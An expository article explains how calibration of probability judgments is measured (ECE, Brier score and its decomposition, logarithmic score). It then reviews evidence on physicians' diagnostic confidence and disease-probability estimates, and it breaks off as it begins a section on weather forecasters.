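# How well calibrated human experts are, and what standard of calibration AI should meet

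## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone assigns to claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of them. The study of calibration developed in weather forecasting, spread to psychology, and now includes the confidence that AI systems assign to their answers.

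Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a diagnosis is 90% certain, and an AI system working from the same records also puts it at 90%. If both are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the diagnoses each gives at 90% should prove right. It is harder to decide how close to nine in ten is close enough. If doctors' 90% diagnoses prove right seven times in ten and the AI's prove right eight times in ten, the AI does better than the doctors but its stated confidence still misleads the patient. Setting a standard first requires a way to measure the gap between stated confidence and how often the diagnoses are right.

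*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true statements among all those the judge gives a certain probability equals that probability. For example, if 70% of the statements a judge gives an 80% probability turn out to be true, the judge is overconfident; if 95% do, the judge is underconfident.

### A hundred diagnoses

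For example, a hypothetical physician makes 100 diagnoses and states her confidence in each. She is 90% confident in 50 of them and gets 35 (70%) right. She is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 (60%) right. She is therefore well calibrated when she is 60% confident, but overconfident by 20 percentage points when she is 90% confident.

The most common summary of calibration for AI models is the expected calibration error (ECE), according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). The tester groups judgments with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that proved right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The physician has a gap of 20 percentage points in one half of her cases and none in the other, so her ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 +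 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The physician uses only two probabilities, so her cases are easy to group. A model may produce 0.83, 0.871 and 0.902 on successive questions, so somebody has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, and that choice can greatly affect the ECE. Suppose the physician had been right on 40 of her 60% cases instead of 30. If the two groups are kept separate, each has a gap of 20 points, one from overconfidence and the other from underconfidence, and the ECE is 0.20. If they are combined, the average stated probability is 75% and 75 of the 100 answers are right, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this problem, in which grouping hides opposite errors.

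Very small groups create the opposite problem, because they show a gap even when the judge is well calibrated. When a group holds a single prediction made at 90%, the gap is 10 points if the prediction is right and 90 if it is wrong. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, concludes that no way of grouping avoids both problems, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the grouped measure biased and sensitive to the number of groups. The usual ECE also covers only the answer the model rates most likely, so a model can score well even if its probabilities for every diagnosis after the first are badly wrong. Small differences in ECE between two models deserve little weight unless both scores were calculated with the same grouping and on many cases.

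### The Brier score and its parts

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters who knew how they were graded could hedge, forecasting something other than what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that gives them no reason to hedge. In the form now usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

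Each correct 90% diagnosis costs the physician (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81. Her 60% diagnoses cost 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong. Over the hundred cases that averages 0.245. (Brier himself added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and hers would be 0.49. Old figures and new ones need checking for this before anyone compares them.)

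Statisticians call a score of this kind a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines this as a rule under which a judge who believes one probability can never expect a lower penalty by stating another. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that stating any other probability raises the expected penalty. Suppose the physician believes that a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right. If she states a probability *p*, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she claims certainty. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so a hospital that graded its doctors this way would encourage them to exaggerate their confidence.

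The Brier score also comes apart into pieces, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973. In the notation of Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, it equals REL − RES + UNC, or in words:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual rate in each group. Murphy called it "reliability", a confusing name because lower values are better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's actual rate and the overall rate. It measures how far the judge's probabilities separate cases with different actual rates. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus itself, which is the score someone would get by stating the overall rate every time.

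For the physician, miscalibration is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.02. She is right 65% of the time overall, and her two groups, at 70% and 60%, each differ from that by five points, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Together these give 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245, as before.

Sorting her cases into surer and less sure improved her score by 0.0025, but overstating her confidence in the surer ones worsened it by eight times as much. A colleague who agrees with all her diagnoses but gives each a 65% chance of being right has no miscalibration and no resolution, and scores 0.2275, which is better than her score. Nobody knows the overall rate in advance, but any constant figure from 52% to 78% would still score better than she does.

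Siegert considers a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration, a test that is easier to fail than one might expect. Siegert constructed an artificial forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right in five of six equally common situations. In the sixth, the forecaster states certainty about an event that happens 55% of the time. That one fault makes the whole set of forecasts score worse than always forecasting 30%.

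The physician's knowledge still has value. If someone used her past record to replace her 90% forecasts with 70% and left her 60% forecasts alone, her score would drop to 0.225, slightly better than the colleague's. This is called recalibration, which means correcting stated probabilities with a rule learned from past cases whose outcomes are known. Recalibration of this sort removes miscalibration but cannot add resolution, because the cases stay in the same two groups.

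| What the judge says about the same 100 diagnoses | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50, 60% on 50 (the physician) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 |
| 70% on 50, 60% on 50 (the physician, recalibrated) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 |
| 50% every time | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The last column uses another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened. The physician narrowly beats someone who always says 50% on the Brier score, but loses to them on the logarithmic score, which penalizes her 15 wrong 90% diagnoses far more heavily. All proper rules rank the ideal forecaster first, but as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, they can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data is collected. Someone therefore has to choose the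 rule to suit its intended use.

### What a calibrated number leaves out

Calibration is distinct from accuracy. The physician and her colleague are right on exactly the same 65 cases, but one is overconfident and the other is perfectly calibrated. A very accurate expert can also be badly calibrated, such as a radiologist who is right on 95% of scans but always states 80% confidence.

Calibration also does not make a forecast informative. A patient learns no more about her own case from the colleague's 65% than from the average for all hundred patients. As Simeone notes, any predictor that ignores the evidence and always gives the base rate is automatically calibrated. Because ECE measures only calibration, such a predictor can score a perfect zero. For this reason, *JUCAL* (2026) calls it a serious defect that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Brier recognized the problem in 1950. To judge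 whether forecasts were useful, he wanted to know how often they were close to 0% or 100%, as well as how well they matched observed rates.

Resolution also doesn't show whether predictions point the right way, because squaring removes the direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which predictions are exactly backwards (0 for everything that happens and 1 for everything that doesn't) but have the highest possible resolution. The miscalibration term does reflect the error, reaching its maximum of 1.

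Researchers disagree about whether calibration or resolution matters more in a doctor. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) describe both positions. Some researchers worry most about overconfidence, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go elsewhere or die, and the doctor often never learns of the mistake. Others argue that doctors rarely need to rate their overall performance but do need to notice the specific case that calls for slowing down, which is closer to resolution. Fraundorf and colleagues think both are probably valuable, and the invented physician shows why. Her ordering of cases is right, if weak, so she would send the right group of cases for a second opinion. But a patient who agreed to surgery because of her 90% confidence would be relying on a figure 20 points too high.

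A single case provides almost no evidence about whether someone is well calibrated. A well-calibrated physician who is 90% sure of each diagnosis will still be wrong about one time in ten. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that one false statement does not invalidate a probability of .7, but if a judge assigns .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong. One contrary case is enough to refute a probability of 0% or 100%. For any probability in between, the number of cases a test needs depends on how small an error it has to detect.

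Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that this is because calibrated probabilities let you work out how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones. One of Höltgen's examples is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have reached another number, and both numbers could have come from calibrated methods. Similarly, among the hundred diagnoses, a patient in the surer half would hear 70% from the recalibrated physician and 65% from the colleague, even though both are calibrated. The 70% is the better number because it uses more of what the physician noticed.

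### Answers, events and ranges

The physician was stating confidence in her own answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate this task with the question "Is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?" The person picks an answer and gives the probability that it is right, which should be at least 50% because there are only two options. Other studies ask for the probability of an event or statement that the researcher has chosen in advance, such as rain tomorrow or pneumonia in this patient, so the answer can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

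The difference affects how to interpret a Brier score. When people forecast the same events, the uncertainty term is the same for all of them. When they rate their own answers, it depends on how often each person is right, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling it "knowledge". For a diagnostician who is right on 90 of the hundred cases, the term is 0.09, compared with 0.2275 for the physician, regardless of how well calibrated either of them is. If a doctor and an AI each rate their own diagnoses and the AI gets the better Brier score, the AI may be better at diagnosis without being better calibrated.

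An estimate of an event's probability can be too high and still be underconfident. A doctor who gives a 30% chance of pneumonia to patients of whom 10% have it overstates the risk. But she is also less certain than the record warrants, because she is only 70% confident that each patient is free of pneumonia when she could be 90% confident.

Measuring calibration requires the judge to state confidence as a number. Fraundorf and colleagues note that medical assessments often collect phrases such as "somewhat confident", which can't be checked against outcomes for overconfidence because they don't correspond to specific probabilities.

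The remaining task is to give a range for a quantity, such as saying with 80% confidence that an infection will clear up in four to six weeks. Calibration on this task is measured by coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. For 80% ranges, coverage should be 80%. People do badly at this. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that 90% ranges contain the true value as little as half the time. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

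Ranges can have the right coverage and still be useless. A judge can achieve exactly 90% by giving nine ranges so wide that they must contain the true value and one so narrow that it can't. Simeone points out a less artificial problem, which is that coverage averaged over all cases is a weaker guarantee than coverage for each kind of case. If one patient in ten is unusual, a set of 90% ranges can hold for every routine patient, fail for every unusual one, and still have 90% coverage overall. A proper score for the whole spread of possible values solves at least the first problem. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the one that meteorologists favour, the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score for the event "the value is at most *x*", added up over every *x*.

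### Three meanings of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" has more than one meaning. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the research into three kinds. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, like a student who thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, and the usual evidence for it is that people give ranges that are too narrow. About 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 5% overplacement, and 31% overprecision.

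Overconfidence can mean overestimating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, or being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate (overprecision), and these errors need not occur together. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did better. Overprecision was more persistent than either of the other errors. The meaning of a finding that doctors or chatbots are "overconfident" therefore depends on which of the three the researchers measured.

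Roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation asked for confidence question by question, as with the physician's hundred diagnoses. In that format overestimation and overprecision are the same thing, so researchers could not distinguish them. A person who was too sure he had *missed* the absinthe question would have to be too sure that the other answer was correct, in which case he would have chosen it. Moore and Healy's solution is to ask about the whole set of questions. The physician's separate probabilities add up to 75 right diagnoses, and she got 65. If she also guesses 75 for her total, she overestimates herself. If she guesses 65, she has a fair idea of her overall record but is still too certain in individual cases, and telling her that she is wrong more often than she thinks would not help her.

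## Physicians' confidence and probability estimates

Researchers have tested doctors' calibration by asking them either how sure they are of their diagnosis or how likely a patient is to have a particular disease. The two kinds of answers need to be interpreted separately, because a doctor who overstates the probability of a disease may be underconfident, as in the earlier example of pneumonia.

### Confidence in a diagnosis

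In a 2013 experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two fairly easy and two hard. Each case came in stages, from the patient's history through to the definitive test, and at each stage the doctors listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their accuracy fell from 55.3% on the easier cases to 5.8% on the harder ones, while their average confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.4.

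If a confidence rating of 7.2 out of 10 means 72%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. These gaps are rough, because a doctor who picks 7 on such a scale may not mean 70%. The contrast between easier and harder cases is more reliable, with accuracy falling by about nine-tenths on the harder cases and confidence by about a ninth. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so they had fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

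Still, two cases that 94% of doctors got wrong are a poor sample of medicine. When nearly everyone is wrong, almost any miscalibration will be overconfidence. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect, so any single figure for doctors' overconfidence will depend on how hard the cases were.

In an earlier experiment with difficult cases, doctors doubted correct diagnoses more often than they were confident in wrong ones. Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, gave nine cases each to 72 medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Each case was a synopsis of two to four pages, and a diagnosis counted as correct if the true disease appeared anywhere on the participant's list. The researchers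 measured confidence by asking how likely the participant would be to seek help with the case, rather than by asking for a probability. According to *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), in Today's Hospitalist, faculty got 50% of the cases right and residents 44%. Confidence did not match correctness in 36% of faculty cases and 37% of residents' cases. Of these mismatches, 36% of the faculty's and 41% of the residents' were confident errors, and the rest were correct diagnoses that the doctor doubted.

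These figures imply that, of every 100 cases, faculty doctors were confident and right in roughly 27, confident and wrong in 13, doubtful and right in 23, and doubtful and wrong in 37. They were therefore right in about two-thirds of the cases where they were confident and 38% of those where they were doubtful. Friedman and colleagues call confidence and correctness "mildly" aligned. Their measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.285 for faculty.

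Wanting help is an imperfect measure of doubt. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis may still call a colleague if the remaining 10% includes something lethal, and this design would count her as doubting herself. That could explain some of the apparent underconfidence. Despite their inexperience, students also did better than faculty on this measure, with confidence matching correctness in 78% of cases. Friedman's explanation in Today's Hospitalist is that the cases were too hard for the students and they knew it. Friedman also thought that misplaced doubt could do harm, because a doctor who seeks advice may then abandon a correct diagnosis.

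*Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025), a French study, is a much better test of calibration in the strict sense. Fifty-two physicians sorted 60 written cases of acute headache into urgent and non-urgent, whereas most earlier studies used fewer than ten cases. Half of the 60 contained at least one warning sign, such as a stiff neck or a sudden onset, that official guidelines treat as a reason to investigate quickly. After each decision, the physicians marked their confidence on an unnumbered line from a random guess (scored as 50%) to complete certainty (100%), so confidence and accuracy were on the same scale.

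The doctors were right 78.6% of the time and on average 87.5% confident. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident, though the nine-point gap is small compared with the ones from 2013. Their confidence averaged 88% or 89% when they were right and 82% to 84% when they were wrong, so it was only a weak sign of accuracy. They did worst on cases with a single warning sign. On a typical case of this kind, only 58% of the doctors chose correctly, compared with about 87% for cases with no warning sign or with several, but they were about as confident as on the other cases. The more accurate doctors were no more confident than the less accurate ones, so the least accurate were the most overconfident.

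Lakhlifi and colleagues also asked the doctors to estimate their overall score at the end. Moore and Healy recommend this check to distinguish an inflated view of one's record from excessive certainty about individual cases. The doctors underestimated their score by about ten points on average. If that result holds up, they knew they made mistakes but couldn't tell well enough which decisions were wrong. But the preprint also gives a median guess of 83%, above the doctors' median accuracy of 78%. These figures conflict with the reported underestimate, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

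Results from other studies differ on how well doctors can tell their correct diagnoses from their incorrect ones. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal medicine residents, confidence was about 12 points higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians diagnosing hormone disorders were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, even though the cases lay outside their main expertise. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a 2026 survey, anaesthesiology residents got 80.9% of factual items right but reported confidence in only 64.2% of their answers. They were underconfident on questions that most of them found easy, although recalling a rule is a different task from diagnosing a patient.

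*Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* argues that physicians in general underappreciate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung found more mixed results in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review of 77 studies, only 33 of which analysed calibration. Some studies found overconfidence and others underconfidence, and there was little evidence that confidence tracked accuracy well. Experience didn't reliably improve calibration, though experienced clinicians seemed better at recognizing complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. The studies also measured different things. Thirteen subtracted accuracy from confidence, eleven compared confidence in right and wrong answers, and thirteen looked for a correlation, so two studies of the same doctors could reach opposite conclusions. The reviewers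 did not grade the studies for quality. It is fair to conclude from this research that doctors are often miscalibrated, but calling them overconfident goes somewhat beyond it.

### Written cases and real diagnoses

Fifty-seven percent of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed used written cases, which are attractive because the researcher knows the right answer. But whoever writes the case has already picked out the facts that matter, which is part of the doctor's job, and the reviewers cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Researchers also tend to choose cases that people are likely to get wrong. For *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, residents recorded their reasoning on 55 cases. Their final diagnoses agreed with the senior physician's in 51 of them, and they rated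 most of the final diagnoses they had suspected from the start as "practically certain". High confidence may be about right on cases like these, although the senior physician may share the resident's mistakes.

An autopsy is a more independent check. According to the magazine Nautilus, autopsy studies find that 15% to 30% of diagnoses at the time of death are wrong, and that in 5% to 10% of deaths the error probably helped to kill the patient. These error rates don't measure calibration unless someone also recorded how sure the doctors were. *Autopsy Revelation*, published by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cites studies in which clinicians had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would turn up a surprise. This reduces the concern that the error rates are high because doctors request autopsies on the patients who puzzle them. It also raises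 more doubt about how well doctors can tell when they might be wrong, at least for patients who die.

Most patients never have an autopsy or any other definitive test, so their doctors seldom learn of such errors. The later section on why some experts are well calibrated covers the effect of missing feedback and attempts to train doctors by supplying it.

### The probability of disease

The largest study comparing doctors' estimates of disease probability with published evidence is *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021). It surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners: 290 residents, 202 attending physicians (who have finished their training) and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each read short scenarios and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result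 and after a negative one. One scenario, on pneumonia, described a 35-year-old smoker with a fever of 38.9°C, a productive cough, worsening shortness of breath and reduced breath sounds on one side.

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
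| Poor blood flow to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Each cell gives the practitioners' median estimate, followed by the range the evidence supports in parentheses. Every median is too high. The estimate for a woman with a positive mammogram is at least five times what the evidence supports, and the estimate for a positive stress test is at least six times.

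The survey also included an old puzzle about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it has a sensitivity of 100%, meaning that it detects everyone who has the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that 95% of healthy people test negative. Respondents had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, and their median answer was 95%.

In a group of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5% also test positive, which is about 50. So there are about 51 positive results and only one of them belongs to a sick person. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes the same calculation:

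P(disease, given a positive result) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

The correct answer is therefore 2%. Respondents who said 95% had probably mistaken the specificity, which is the share of healthy people who test negative, for the chance that a positive result is right. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports a survey in which clinicians answered statistical exercises and were confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Its review of earlier work cites the same finding for questions about positive tests.

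It would be natural to conclude that doctors can't interpret tests. For the clinical scenarios that is only partly true, and the easiest way to see why is to put Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the result occurs in sick people than in healthy ones. (In the puzzle the ratio is 100/5 = 20, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into 20 to 999, or 2% again.)

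Morgan and colleagues put the likelihood ratio for a positive chest X-ray at about 2.6. The practitioners started at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, so a positive result should have raised their estimate to about 10 to 1, or 91%. They said 95%. For a positive mammogram, the ratio is between 13 and 33, which should raise an estimate of 5% to between 41% and 63%. The median answer of 50% looks absurd beside the evidence range, but it is close to what Bayes' rule gives from that starting point. For a positive stress test, the ratio is between 2 and 2.7, which should raise an estimate of 10% to about 20%, but the practitioners went to 70%.

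These calculations use medians for the whole group. When Morgan and colleagues calculated a ratio for each practitioner, the median for the positive mammogram was 44, so many practitioners did read too much into the result. But the researchers attribute most of the overestimation to the starting probabilities. That may be good news, since teaching doctors how common a disease is should be easier than teaching them Bayes' rule.

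*Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan*, a small French study of intensive care doctors, supports that hope. Researchers asked 25 doctors how often patients with weakened immune systems and failing lungs have a rare form of pneumonia. Their median overestimate was 16 percentage points, and specialists in the disease overestimated too. After the doctors saw the rate the researchers had measured, the median overestimate fell to 2 points.

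### Who decides what is correct

A panel of physicians set the evidence ranges in Morgan's survey by reviewing published studies and reaching a consensus, and another panel might have chosen different ranges. *Predicting Pneumonia in Adults with Respiratory Illness* provides an outside check on the pneumonia range. It applies a published scoring rule to a man with the same fever as the survey's patient, a nearly identical heart rate and four of the rule's five warning signs, which gives a 27% chance of pneumonia in primary care. That is within the panel's range and far below 80%. The article then raises the man's probability because he came to a clinic for homeless people, who tend to seek care late. The right estimate therefore depends on the setting. Many of Morgan's respondents worked in academic hospitals, where patients are sicker. That may explain some of their overestimation, but it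 can't plausibly explain a breast cancer estimate about twenty times too high.

Some of the errors can be detected without a panel because the estimates contradict each other. If a positive mammogram raises the probability of cancer, a negative one must lower it, because the probability before the test is the average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by how often each result occurs. The practitioners' medians were 5% before the test, 50% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. These are consistent only if the test never comes back positive. Group medians can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent, but the individual ratios suggest the same error, since the median practitioner made no adjustment for a negative mammogram. Course material from the University of California, San Francisco describes a similar failure. Clinicians estimated the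 probabilities of several supposedly mutually exclusive diagnoses for one patient with chest pain, and each doctor's estimates usually added up to much more than 100%. Their estimates for active coronary artery disease ranged from 1% to 99%, so some were far off whether or not the patient had it.

The attending physicians in Morgan's survey were not consistently more accurate than the residents, who made up more than half of the respondents and had a median of 1.5 years in practice. The attending physicians' median estimate for breast cancer before the mammogram was 2%, better than the residents' 5%, but their estimates were worse for pneumonia (85% against 80%) and for a urinary infection after a positive culture (90% against 77.5%). *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* also found overestimates among 414 Turkish family physicians, who averaged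 17 years in the profession. Their median estimate for breast cancer before testing was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%. They estimated 5% for both cervical and colorectal cancer, but the correct figures were 0.01% and 0.06%.

### Estimates for real patients

Doctors who see the patient have a lot of information that a scenario leaves out, and they have a reason to be careful. In the classic study, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981), physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia in the patients they were treating. *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995) reports that when physicians put the probability at 90%, pneumonia was present in 20% of cases. (Later authors repeat what seems to be the same finding as "about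 15%".) Yet the doctors were sensitive to the relative importance of symptoms and seemed to use base rates correctly, so their estimates had some resolution despite very poor calibration.

Dawson reviewed several other studies of real patients. Doctors who saw adults with sore throats gave an average probability of 62% for streptococcal infection, and 8% of the patients had it. Doctors did much better with possible heart attacks in emergency departments. Their estimates were generally well calibrated, apart from some overestimation between 30% and 70%. They were also good at distinguishing patients who were having heart attacks from those who weren't. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the patient having the heart attack had been given the higher probability about 87% of the time. The equivalent figure for sore throats was 67%, and guessing would give 50%.

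Clinicians did less well in *Clinician Gestalt Estimate of Pretest Probability for Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Kline and Stubblefield, 2013), which compared their unaided estimates with a computerized method in 840 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath. Acute coronary syndrome covers heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them. *Computer more accurate than clinical gestalt in predicting ACS* (Bishara, 2013) reports that the clinicians' average estimate for it was 17%, while the true rate was 2.7%. They scored only 64% on the scale just described for separating patients with the syndrome from those without it. But according to *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*, the researchers had left out anyone with an abnormal heart tracing or an obvious need for admission. This exclusion removed the easy cases and left just 23 patients with the disease. Two-thirds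 of the assessments came from fully qualified emergency physicians, so inexperience is again a poor explanation for the errors.

Doctors who say they are certain that a patient has acute coronary syndrome are also overconfident. In a study summarized in JournalFeed's *Can Gestalt Rule In or Rule Out ACS?*, 71.2% of the patients who emergency physicians said "definitely" had the syndrome did have it. Doctors seem more reliable when they think a disease is unlikely. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* includes a study of 2,477 emergency patients with a possible blood clot in the lung. Among the patients whose chance of a clot doctors put below 15%, 2.6% had one.

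In one large study, doctors diagnosed pneumonia less often than it occurred. Doctors in 12 European countries examined 2,810 patients with an acute cough and said whether each had pneumonia, and every patient then had a chest X-ray. The X-rays showed pneumonia in 140 patients, or 5%. Fierce Healthcare reported that the doctors wrongly diagnosed it in only 31 patients, and Medical Xpress (2013) quotes the lead researcher, Saskia van Vugt, as saying that they missed a majority of the real cases. They therefore diagnosed pneumonia in fewer than 101 patients, or under 4%. This result is compatible with inflated probabilities because the doctors gave only yes-or-no answers, and a doctor who gives a 30% chance of pneumonia to someone whose real chance is 5% will still say "no". But it does show that inflated probabilities on a survey need not lead to many false diagnoses in the clinic.

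Doctors' probability estimates are probably best when they predict survival. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, four groups of physicians estimated patients' chances of survival on entering intensive care, and all four were reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced did better overall because they were better at distinguishing patients who would live from those who would die. Dawson's review found that physicians in other intensive care studies made this distinction similarly well, but their calibration varied. When predicting whether seriously ill hospital patients would survive the next two to six months, physicians tended to overestimate deaths, but they were more accurate when they were more confident, which Dawson notes is unlike many other findings. Results are worse for outcomes that are harder to predict. NEJM Journal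 Watch describes a study in which 47 physicians and 128 nurses predicted six outcomes for 303 intensive care patients, including whether they would be able to walk, use the toilet and think clearly six months later. The predictions were better than chance, with fair to moderate accuracy.

### When missing the disease is worse

Doctors may overestimate the probability of a disease because missing it would be worse than a false alarm. Dawson calls this value-induced bias, or anticipated regret, and cites work by Thomas Wallsten and by Roy Poses that found such overestimates in medical settings. Physicians' survival forecasts show a bias in the opposite direction, toward the better outcome. When researchers had physicians describe their full range of beliefs about how long patients would live, those beliefs were poorly calibrated and too optimistic about survival. The bias grew when the physicians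 had to give a single forecast.

If this is what is happening, a doctor who gives an inflated probability may still be making a sensible decision. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 15% chance of pneumonia, and her decision threshold, the probability above which antibiotics are worth giving, is 10%. She should prescribe, and she can do so while saying "15%". If she says "80%" because pneumonia is dangerous, she has counted the danger twice, once in the threshold and once in the probability. The prescription is the same, but a colleague who takes over the patient, or a patient who minds the side effects more than the doctor does, would then be relying on the wrong number.

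The harm of missing a disease can't explain all of the overestimation. The 1-in-1,000 puzzle names no disease and involves no patient, yet practitioners still answered 95%. The explanation also fits poorly with the European doctors, who missed most of the pneumonia among their patients. Morgan and colleagues suggest it for the infections in their survey, where it is more persuasive because doctors often have good reason to give antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely. After a clear chest X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics.

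Many of the treatments that went with these estimates are hard to defend. 71% of respondents would have given antibiotics to a man with a positive urine culture but no pain or difficulty urinating, whose chance of having an infection was at most 8.3%. After a positive stress test, 78% would have treated a woman for heart disease, though her chance of having it was at most 11%. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, by Christensen-Szalanski, most physicians appeared to use a threshold to decide whether to treat a patient as having pneumonia, as a rational decision maker would, but the threshold varied widely among physicians.

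## Forecasters in weather, geopolitics, intelligence and economics

Few doctors see their stated probabilities compared with what happened to their patients. Some other professions make forecasts that anyone can check once the outcome is known, and researchers have scored very large numbers of them. Weather forecasters score well, as do volunteers in a forecasting tournament on world events. Economists and finance executives did much worse when forecasting a year or more ahead. The evidence on intelligence and security officials is contradictory. The two largest studies would call for opposite corrections, so it matters why they disagree.

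### Weather

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) described results from routine forecasts and experiments, and concluded that forecasters can give reliable (Murphy's term for well-calibrated) probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. Psychologists have treated weather forecasters as the model of good calibration ever since.

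*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports a much larger test of probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts. It compares 12.8 million forecasts, collected over two years for 734 weather stations across the mainland United States, with the rain that fell. The forecasts came from the National Weather Service (up to three days ahead) and two private companies, the Weather Channel (up to nine days) and CustomWeather (up to fourteen).

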